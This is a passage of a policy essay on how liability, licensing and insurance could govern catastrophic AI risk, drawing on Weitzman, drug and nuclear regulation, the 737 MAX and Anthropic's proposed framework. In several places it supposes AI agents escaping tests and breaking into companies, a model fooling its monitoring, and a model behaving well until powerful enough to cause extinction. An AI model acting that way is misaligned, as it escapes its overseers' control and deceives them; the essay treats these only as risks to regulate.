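How much this gap matters depends on how much of the expected harm comes from the largest accidents. Some kinds of loss roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*α*, where *m* is the smallest loss and *α* is the tail exponent. A lower exponent makes huge losses more common.

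The table compares two exponents for accidents that cost at least $10 million, caused by a developer with $100 billion.

| | *α* = 1.1 | *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $19 million | $14 million |
| Average loss | $110 million | $20 million |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $100 billion | 0.004 percent | 0.000001 percent |
| Share of expected harm beyond the developer's assets | 36 percent | 0.005 percent |

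The last row counts only the part of each loss above $100 billion, which the developer would not pay. With an exponent of 2, that part is negligible and liability works almost perfectly. With an exponent of 1.1, only one accident in 25,000 causes a loss greater than the developer's assets, but the part above $100 billion makes up more than a third of the expected harm. In that case, a precaution that kept every loss below $100 billion would save the public an average of $40 million per accident without reducing what the developer pays.

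Nobody knows whether AI accidents follow this pattern, and even if they do, it would take many accidents to estimate the exponent precisely. If a hundred accidents gave an estimate of 1.1, the 95 percent range would run from about 0.9 to 1.3. At 1.3, only about 5 percent of the expected harm lies beyond the developer's assets, while at 1 or below, the expected harm is infinite. With an exponent of 1.1, the chance that any of those hundred accidents had exceeded $100 billion would be only 1 in 250.

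No real loss is infinite, and the 36 percent figure depends partly on losses bigger than the world economy. If no accident could cost more than $100 trillion, a little less than the world's annual output, the share would fall to 22 percent, which is still far too much for a government to leave to the courts.

### Charges or limits

Charging developers in advance, or limiting what they may do, would make their ability to pay for a disaster afterwards matter less. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when a charge works better than a limit, and when the reverse is true. A government that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result with either, so the choice matters only when the government is unsure what safety will cost.

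Suppose a regulator wants a developer to test each model for ten weeks. After ten weeks, another week would cost the developer $10 million and save the public $10 million in expected harm. The cost of another week rises by $1 million with each week of testing. The regulator's estimate of this cost may be $3 million too high or $3 million too low, with equal chances. The regulator can order ten weeks of testing, or it can charge the developer $10 million for every week short of twenty.

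If testing turns out to be expensive, a developer that faces the charge stops after seven weeks. If testing turns out to be cheap, it continues for thirteen. This flexibility saves money, but the public sometimes gets much less testing than the regulator intended. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a charge is:

Δ = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²)

Here *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of another week (9 in this example). *C*″ is how fast that cost rises (1), and *B*″ is how fast the benefit of another week changes, which is negative because the benefit falls.

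| Benefit of another week | *B*″ | Δ | Better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly | −0.2 | +$3.6 million | Charge |
| Falls fast | −3 | −$9 million | Fixed requirement |

In the second case, a developer that stops at seven weeks skips a week of testing that would have been worth about $19 million to the public.

The result depends on how quickly marginal damage rises, not on how large the total damage is. If every week of testing cut the chance of an epidemic by the same amount, *B*″ would be zero and a charge would work better, however severe the epidemic. A limit is better when falling slightly short has severe consequences. In Weitzman's example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, and a government that only announced a price for flights might get too few. AI could have similar thresholds, for instance if a model either can or cannot guide a novice through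 the last step of making a pathogen. But nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities usually appear so abruptly.

Weitzman's practical reasons for preferring limits apply more clearly. He notes that charges are at a disadvantage when a regulator can check whether a company has passed a test but cannot measure its output on a continuous scale, and no continuous measure of catastrophic risk exists. Charges also save the most when many companies have different costs, as with pollution, but frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar methods.

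The argument partly carries over to countries that affect one another. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each country can choose between a charge and a limit by comparing its own slopes, provided the countries' uncertainties are independent.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) reached a more controversial result, which he called the dismal theorem. Under this theorem, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may set no upper limit on how much people should give up today to protect themselves against a disaster whose probability they cannot measure.

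If shocks to future living standards follow a normal curve of known width, extreme shocks are so unlikely that they hardly affect the expected value of protection. In practice, people have to estimate the width from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in that estimate produces a curve with fatter tails, on which the probability of a shock falls only as a power of its size. But the value of having a little more to live on after a shock rises exponentially with its size. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of protection is infinite, however many observations people have collected.

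Weitzman keeps the value of protection finite by assuming a level of consumption below which people die. If a life is worth about 100 times a person's annual consumption, his formula puts that level at 1 percent of today's consumption. If a life is worth ten times more, the level drops to 0.1 percent and the value of protection rises. The value is therefore finite but still large, and it depends on an assumption nobody can check.

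In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of probability curve matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which often are not met. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions in three widely used climate models. Two of the models did not support the theorem, and the third supported it mainly when the researchers gave future losses almost as much weight as present ones.

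Many harms from AI, such as a chatbot's bad advice to one user, have an obvious limit, and Weitzman agrees that his problem disappears when people know that losses are limited. An engineered epidemic or a loss of control has no such limit. Even there, the theorem does not determine what a government should do. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that advanced AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so slowing it down could also cause an enormous loss. The theorem is more useful as a warning against judging rare disasters by the average of past accidents.

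### What a licence would test

Licensing can work even when a developer could not pay for a disaster, but only if the licensing authority can recognise a dangerous model in advance. The step that requires permission determines what the authority can examine.

| Permission to | What the authority could examine | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Security, containment plans and the developer's record | What the finished model can do |
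| Use it inside the company | The model's dangerous abilities and the barriers around it | Theft during training and later misuse by customers |
| Release it | The model together with its safeguards | Thefts and escapes before release |

Guha and colleagues say that most licensing proposals concern release. The main attacker in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal model, so a release licence would not have covered it. Some researchers would therefore also license training, on condition that the developer protects the model against theft and assesses its risks before training starts.

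An authority will make mistakes at any of these points. Suppose 1,000 models need permission and ten are dangerous. The authority's test catches eight of the ten but also holds back a tenth of the safe models, or 99. If each needless delay costs $1 billion, society pays $99 billion to stop eight dangerous models, or about $12 billion each. That is worth paying if a dangerous model could start an epidemic, but not if the worst it could do is give bad tax advice. Licensing is therefore suited to catastrophic risks and poorly suited to ordinary accidents.

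People trust a licence, so licensing could weaken the other safeguards against the two dangerous models that pass the test. Suppose monitoring by developers and caution by customers would stop 80 percent of dangerous models from causing a disaster, and the rest would each cause one. Without licensing, the ten dangerous models would cause two disasters. If licensing led everyone to drop those other safeguards, the two models that passed would also cause two disasters, and the $99 billion would have prevented none. A licensing law should therefore leave monitoring duties and liability in place after approval.

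### Drug approval

A licensing law also needs a rule for when the authority has not decided. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, usually 60 days. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period.

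In late 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed some 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States, where patients had received it only in trials. In 1962 Congress abolished approval by default, and companies have since had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal AI law would be weaker than the 1938 rule. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate frontier models before release but could not block them. A developer could also go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so a centre too understaffed to finish its tests in time would have little effect.

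Making everyone wait for approval can do serious harm. Guha and colleagues report that the median drug review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 a standard review took about ten months, but researchers think the FDA may have saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence. The best open-weight AI models are about four months behind the frontier, so a ten-month review might end after anyone could download a comparable model.

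High costs can also protect large companies from competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion. That sum includes research as well as approval, but a small company has to pay all of it before it sells anything.

The FDA has two advantages that an AI authority would lack. First, a drug has a stated use, so a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. Second, when a trial misses a rare side effect, the drug harms patients one at a time. The FDA can therefore withdraw the drug after the first reports, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters.

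### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have to judge the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened, as AI regulators would. Engineers estimate that chance by breaking a large accident into smaller failures that they have observed. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts and its backup also fails once in 1,000, both fail once in a million attempts, as long as no single cause can disable both.

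The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed a weakness in this approach. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water, so part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated found that regulators had concentrated on equipment and paid too little attention to the people running it. The same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier without serious damage, but no warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

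An AI developer could similarly estimate the chance that all its safeguards will fail by multiplying the chances that its containment, its monitoring and its model's training to refuse dangerous requests will each fail. But a model that can fool the monitoring may also be able to escape its test environment, so these failures are unlikely to be independent. If each safeguard had a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three failed could range from one in a million, if the failures were independent, to one in a hundred, if they always happened together. An authority that accepted the lower figure could underestimate the risk of all three failing by a factor of 10,000 when it licensed the model.

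Winter and Bullock think it likely that hundreds of thousands of people died early from air pollution because regulation, including licensing, made nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels. High interest rates, slower growth in demand and poor construction management also made American reactors uneconomic, so regulation was probably responsible for only some of those deaths. Even a small share of them would be a serious harm, and officials who delay a useful technology do not have to face the people it would have saved.

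### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft better than FAA officials did. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees doing this work perceived potential undue pressure. During development, Boeing made the MCAS flight control software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Airlines and regulators abroad relied on the FAA's certificate, so hundreds of aircraft entered service around the world on the basis of this one review.

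Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing designed software that relied on one sensor, and did not tell pilots that the software existed. More FAA engineers might have caught this, but they would still have needed Boeing to tell them how the design had changed, because a licence does not remove the information asymmetry between a company and its regulator.

After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Aviation authorities could at least learn from the first mistake, whereas an authority that wrongly licensed a model capable of starting an epidemic might not discover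 its mistake until an epidemic had begun.

AI regulators would have the same reason to delegate as the FAA has. Under OpenAI's plan, the federal centre would develop some of its testing methods with the companies whose models it tests. Khan notes that loss of control still has no agreed test, so whoever writes the first one will largely decide what counts as passing. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would still need access to the models and people who know how to test them.

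### Anthropic's proposal

Dario Amodei nevertheless compared AI to aviation when he called for new laws in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports his view that AI models should pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do. His company, Anthropic, had supported state disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that progress is now too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

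The detailed framework from Anthropic (2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four dangers:

- help with biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- automated research that could make the other three worse

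Developers would publish a summary of the results, and a report on their overall risk at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review each report, with access to the full version and to the developer's most capable models.

A government agency could seek fines, or a ban on releasing further models, if a developer skipped these steps or if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access. It could do the same if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that safeguards did not remove. In extreme cases it could restrict models already in use.

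This is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. A developer could train a model without permission and release it without waiting for the agency's approval. The agency would act only after it found a violation, which is closer to grounding an aircraft than to certifying one before it carries passengers. A model that could do irreversible harm within days might do so before the agency acted.

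Anthropic also suggests ways to stop the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to ask a court for any penalty, with a faster procedure in emergencies. Legislators could also allow it to act only on the violations on the list, not on its own assessment of risk. This would keep officials from blocking a model because they disliked the company, but also from acting on a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed. METR has doubts about whether Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk, so such a miss is a realistic possibility.

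A government without such a procedure may use a cruder tool. In June 2026, the Trump administration's export controls cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for about two weeks (Fortune, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The thresholds partly address this concern by exempting small companies. But Khan's objection to OpenAI's plan also applies here, because the requirements would become a barrier for a start-up just as it reached the frontier.

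The exemption is also a problem for tail catastrophes because liability gives small developers the weakest reason to take care. If training a dangerous model becomes cheap, the framework would exempt the companies that most need supervision. Anthropic accepts that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

### Whether anyone can run the tests

Guha and colleagues doubt that an authority could write good tests for a general-purpose model. A crash test imitates a real crash, but when a developer finishes training a general-purpose model, nobody knows all the ways it will be used. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, but each had a defined medical purpose.

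This is a strong objection to a licence that certifies a model as safe for every use. It is weaker against Anthropic's approach, which names the dangers in advance. Biologists can judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work without knowing how else customers might use the model. The objection still holds for loss of control, because evaluators do not agree on what to measure.

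Updates also make licensing difficult. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, but AI developers change their models often, and a small change can weaken a safeguard. Requiring a new licence for every update might lead developers to delay security fixes, while requiring none would soon leave the licence out of date. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI medical devices agree in advance on limited changes that need no further approval. An AI authority could do the same for routine fixes and require new tests whenever a developer added a major capability or removed a safeguard.

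Guha and colleagues also expect evasion, especially by developers abroad, and warn that better methods will let smaller models match those that need a licence. Licensing frontier models would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability but not prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if governments and companies used it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for an outbreak.

### Capacity before rules

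Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid licensing and other strict rules for now, and to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. That means recruiting experts, setting up secure ways to test models and share information, and preparing flexible legal powers. They reject a licensing system that would permit only models already proven safe, because rules tend to outlast the reasons for them and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete.

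Their case against detailed tests is persuasive while evaluators are still working out what to measure. A law that fixed today's tests in place could leave developers preparing for the wrong danger for years. Spending on expertise has no comparable drawback, because officials will need that expertise whichever instrument the government chooses.

But Winter and Bullock would delay strict rules until they are clearly needed. A government can watch the harm from pollution or bad medical advice grow and then respond, but the first clear evidence of an engineered epidemic may be the epidemic itself. Yet Winter and Bullock warn that institutions take years to build and that a government that waits for unmistakable risks will probably start too late. A legislature may also need years to grant legal powers, while a developer may need only months to train the next model.

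A government could instead begin with the parts of a licence it can judge. Inspectors can already check basic computer security, so a law could make it a condition of training or using the most capable models. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could follow as a condition of release, with government scientists repeating some of the developer's work. For loss of control, a legislature could now create the power to refuse permission but leave it unused until evaluators have a test they trust. Officials would still have to decide when a test was good enough, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that it was not.

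Anthropic's framework also calls for screening orders of synthetic DNA, monitoring for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. These measures would help even if nobody found the dangerous model, or if it came from a developer that no licence could reach.

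## Insurance as a form of regulation

Some economists and lawyers hope that insurers can do part of a regulator's work, an idea they call regulation by insurance. Their reason is that an insurer can lose money by misjudging a developer, through claims if it covers a careless one and through lost premiums if it turns away a careful one. An official does not bear the financial losses from licensing a dangerous model or delaying a safe one. Moral hazard works against regulation by insurance, because a developer whose insurer pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them.

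### How cover changes a developer's incentives

Suppose a developer with $300 million in assets has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm for which it would be liable. Better containment would cost $6 million a year and halve that chance, saving the public $10 million a year on average. The developer's own savings would depend on its insurance.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from containment | Worth $6 million? |
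|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $3 million, because it can lose only its assets | No |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| Fixed premium, but the developer pays the first $100 million of a claim | $1 million | No |
| Full cover at a premium equal to the expected harm | $10 million | Yes |

Compared with having no insurance, a fixed premium makes the developer less careful and a premium that tracks the risk makes it more careful. But this developer would not choose to buy the risk-tracking policy, which would cost it $16 million a year including containment. Going uninsured costs it an expected $6 million because it is judgment-proof. A law or a powerful customer would have to require cover.

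An insurer that can't calculate what a precaution is worth can still make it a condition of cover, send inspectors to check, and refuse to pay claims if the client has dropped it. Insurers also sometimes pay for safety research. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. An insurer with many competitors has less reason to fund such research, since a rival can offer lower premiums to the clients that the research has made safer.

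Car insurance has both increased and reduced risk. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that laws requiring drivers to carry insurance had increased traffic deaths. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman later studied drivers who let an insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became about 30 percent safer while they were monitored.

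### Trout's two questions

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 article by Cristian Trout, examines two questions about any industry. The first is whether something distorts companies' safety decisions in a way that an insurer could correct. If so, the second is whether the insurer will actually correct it.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could benefit if governments took up the idea. The company did not fund the article, and one of the article's conclusions goes against the company's interest. Trout sees little reason for governments to require cover for small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers, which is what the AI policies on sale mostly insure, because developers already lose business when their products are unreliable and a market for such cover is forming without government help.

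He finds that an insurer could correct more problems where a catastrophe would harm outsiders. Research on rare dangers is expensive, and rivals can copy the results, so each developer does too little of it. Overconfident founders add to the problem. A single insurer covering all the leading developers could do the research once for everyone. Like a common limit, it could also require the same precautions from each of them, so that none fell behind by taking care.

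On the second question, Trout worries most that an insurer will reduce its clients' liability without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, hire lawyers who keep investigation findings from victims. He therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which leaves less for lawyers to argue about. Hadfield and Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers also cannot price AI risk without clear rules.

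### The $20 billion test, repeated

Other advocates of AI insurance, and Trout himself in earlier work, had treated judgment-proofness as the main distortion. To check this, Trout first looked for the most insurance a company can buy. A few companies, such as airlines and nuclear operators, hold several policies worth billions of dollars each, but he concluded that no company's total exceeds $20 billion. He then asked whether each AI developer could survive an unexpected bill of that size.

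In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could have paid the bill. He was unsure about OpenAI, which would have depended on its investors for the cash. He thought the bill could plausibly bankrupt Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion and had annualised revenue of about $2 billion.

Anthropic's financial position has changed greatly. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in June. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), investors bought about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November, and its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. A $20 billion bill would be a little over 1 percent of that value.

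Anthropic's shares would fall after a disaster, as BP's shares fell by more than half in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. But even a 90 percent fall would leave Anthropic worth $175 billion. It would still have to raise the cash, perhaps by selling new shares to nervous investors, but it now passes the test comfortably.

This strengthens Trout's conclusion that judgment-proofness is not the main problem for harms of up to $20 billion. The largest developers already stand to lose that much, so compulsory insurance would hardly increase their potential losses. Small developers still could not pay for such harms. For harms in the trillions, every developer is judgment-proof, and so is the insurance industry, since American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023.

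### Oil wells, fuel tanks and boilers

The best evidence that compulsory cover makes companies safer comes from small companies. When an oil or gas well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from contaminating groundwater. Many small operators in Texas went bankrupt and left the job to the state. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring operators to buy a bond, under which a private company pays for plugging if the operator does not. An operator with 11 to 99 wells needed a $50,000 bond, which could be as little as $505 per well.

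In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower found that about 6 percent of producers left the industry almost immediately. These producers tended to have poor environmental records, and most of their wells passed to larger companies. Operators abandoned roughly two-thirds fewer wells, and violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter.

A bond creates little moral hazard because, unlike an ordinary insurer, the company that pays a claim can recover the money from the operator. Much of the improvement came from driving out weak companies. A similar rule for AI would therefore mainly affect small developers, including those that adapt other companies' models, and would do little to change the behaviour of a developer worth a trillion dollars.

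Fuel tanks provide a cleaner test of pricing. Petrol stations in Michigan once relied on a state fund to clean up leaks from their underground tanks, and their payments did not depend on the tanks' condition. Michigan closed the fund to new claims in the 1990s, and stations turned to private insurers, which charged more for old or single-walled tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) compared Michigan with neighbouring states that kept their funds and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. These insurers could observe what made a tank dangerous. An AI insurer can check how well a developer guards its model's parameters, but it has no measure comparable to a tank's age for judging whether the model's aims are reliable.

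Inspection can do more than pricing when an expert can see the danger. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866, the year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded. It spent more on inspecting boilers than on paying claims, and owners who ignored its inspectors lost their insurance. In 1870 the inspectors examined more than 10,000 boilers, found nearly 500 dangerous defects and condemned 45 boilers.

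Hartford insured only owners who chose to buy coverage, and they were probably more careful than most. In 1905 the company counted about 450 boiler explosions across the country, which killed nearly 400 people. One explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the state responded with compulsory rules on how to build boilers. Hartford's engineers later helped write the national code that many states adopted. The insurer had learned what made a boiler safe, but a law was needed to apply those lessons to uninsured owners.

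### Nuclear power

In the 1950s private insurers would not offer nearly enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and arranged funding for claims up to that limit, partly from the government. Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with industry money, and in 2024 it extended the scheme to 2065.

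| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, under a policy that each site must have | $500 million |
| Second | Every reactor operator in the country, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress has promised to consider what to do | Not fixed |

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what the inspectors find. It insured Three Mile Island when the 1979 accident happened. It paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and quickly gave money to families who had left their homes. The insurance scheme had not prevented the accident, but it compensated people well afterwards.

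By then, every operator was also liable to pay for the others' accidents through the second layer. That should have given them a reason to watch one another, but Trout notes that they set up a body to do so, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after Three Mile Island. The institute inspects plants and reports on them to their owners. Operators must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's own insurer, a mutual owned by its customers. Trout calls the result an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

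The mutual's influence is hard to separate from the government's, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after 1979 and could close a plant. The institute has relied on this power, and once helped force out a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

The limit on liability also reduces operators' incentive to prevent the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would cost 7.9 trillion yen (then about $70 billion), more than four times the American limit.

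An AI version of the scheme would also do little about anonymous misuse, as is true of liability in general, because the harm would be hard to trace. As the newsletter writer Reddy argues, victims can trace radiation to a reactor far more easily than they could trace an epidemic to a model's answers.

### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would learn which precautions stopped attacks and reward the companies that took them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the market grew but insurers neither learned which precautions worked nor rewarded companies for taking them.

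Cyber insurers mostly rely on a long questionnaire and do not test their clients' computers. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity after the password) and still have old accounts without it. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers set the premium by the client's revenue and industry, so better security saves the client little or nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, because insurers have little data on AI accidents and lack the expertise to judge a model.

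Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced risk fairly well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but claims still came to only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to insurers' failure to understand ransomware. Even if Trout is right about the cause, his figures show only that insurers collected enough to cover claims, partly because they excluded the worst catastrophes, and an insurer can do that without making any client safer.

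Cyber insurers have probably helped spread some basic precautions. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their anxiety with making multi-factor authentication standard, although some companies would have adopted it anyway. AI insurers could similarly help spread measures that are easy to describe and check, such as logs that agents can't alter. The example of cyber insurance gives much less reason to expect AI insurers to solve a problem that developers have not.

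Schwarcz and Wolff also warn against waiting. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington.

### What insurers exclude and offer

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they usually cover it by default, and American courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers are now changing the wording to exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

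A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, for example, has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance, and Beazley asks clients how they govern their use of AI before covering them. But CSIS found that these policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per client.

Frontier developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In the same IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

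Insurers are cautious partly because many of their clients use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year. If a single fault in one model would trigger all of them, the insurer will probably pay nothing for centuries and then owe $10 billion at once. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but premiums of $10 million a year would cover them only if they were independent.

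CSIS calls the exclusions regulation by withdrawal and fears they will slow the adoption of AI. They may also prevent some accidents, if a hospital decides not to use a diagnostic model it can't insure. But the pressure falls on businesses that use AI, including careful ones. A hospital's loss of cover doesn't give a developer any more reason to contain agents that might escape from a test.

### Two ways to require cover

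Existing insurance policies also exclude most of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A government that wants insurers to deal with these dangers will probably have to make coverage mandatory, and Trout compares two ways of doing so.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers at the frontier |
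| Harms | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Can a developer use its own insurance subsidiary? | Yes | No |
| What Trout expects | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims to teach them the risk | One specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

The rule on subsidiaries matters because many large companies own an insurer that covers only the parent. A developer that used one would be paying premiums to itself, and no outsider would examine its safety. Trout expects the largest developers to insure themselves this way under the broad mandate.

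Under the narrow mandate, the problem is finding an insurer. People in the industry told Trout that a few insurers might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He thinks insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if they refused.

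A mutual would need more than premiums to start with. If five developers each paid 8 percent a year for $2 billion of cover, the mutual would collect $800 million a year, so a single full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. The members would have to put in capital, or the mutual would have to buy insurance of its own.

Premiums of that size would not influence the largest developers much. A 10 percent discount for good containment would save each one $16 million a year, which is very little to a company that can raise $81 billion in a day. The conditions of cover would matter far more because a developer could not legally operate without insurance. An insurer able to refuse it would have much the same power as a licensing authority.

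That power would be in private hands. The members of a mutual choose its board, so the established developers could agree on conditions that are lenient or that a newcomer could not meet. Trout suggests that developers lend the mutual their engineers, which would supply expertise but create the same conflict of interest that Boeing's employees had when they certified its aircraft. Under a negligence rule, a sole insurer would also have reason to keep the industry's standards low, because courts often judge a company's care by what other companies do.

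The narrow mandate is still the better of the two, because it addresses harms that neither customers nor existing insurance policies account for. Regulators would need the right to inspect the insurer's work and to impose stricter conditions. Nuclear operators policed one another under federal oversight, and their experience doesn't suggest that a mutual insurer of AI developers would do as well without it.

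### When no private insurer can pay

Governments often become the insurer of last resort. When terrorism cover became scarce after the attacks of September 2001, Congress agreed that the federal government would pay most of the insured losses from a very large attack. The government now pays 80 percent of insured losses above each insurer's own share, up to an overall limit of $100 billion. It charges nothing in advance, so the arrangement keeps cover available but does not reward anyone for reducing the risk.

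CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI, modelled partly on Price-Anderson. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that the precedent transfers easily. She argues that vaccines and electricity clearly benefit the public, while the case for using public money to insure private AI companies is less settled.

A poorly designed government backstop could also make developers less careful. Suppose the government promised to pay for all harm above $20 billion and gave up any claim against the developer. A developer that would still be worth $175 billion after a disaster would then have $155 billion less at stake. The government could avoid this by paying victims immediately and then recovering as much as it could from the developer.

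Trout proposes that the government charge developers a risk-based premium for disasters too large for any private insurer to cover. The premium would work like a Pigouvian tax, and the money could fund safety research. But officials would have to estimate each developer's risk.

Even this kind of insurance cannot cover human extinction. Nobody would survive to make a claim or pay one, so an insurer that covered "all AI catastrophes" would have no financial reason to care about the chance of extinction itself. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller disasters would help prevent the largest one. This is plausible for containment, since a barrier that stops an agent from attacking a power grid may also stop it from doing something worse. But it is less plausible for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to cause extinction, because insurers would have no smaller disasters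 to learn from first.

A government could still tax developers for the risk of extinction, because a tax does not depend on a later payout. But officials would have no sound way to set the amount, since neither tests nor accident records can show whether a developer's annual chance of causing extinction is one in a million or one in a billion. If they valued each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the developer would owe $8 billion a year at the higher probability and $8 million at the lower.

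## Risks that combine failures, and instruments that interfere

A single AI risk often involves several failures at once, so no one instrument covers it. The table sorts four hard cases.

| Case | Failures present | Instruments they call for | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and break into another company | Externality, information asymmetry, perhaps a collective action problem | Liability, incident reports, containment standards | Break-ins that nobody traces to a developer |
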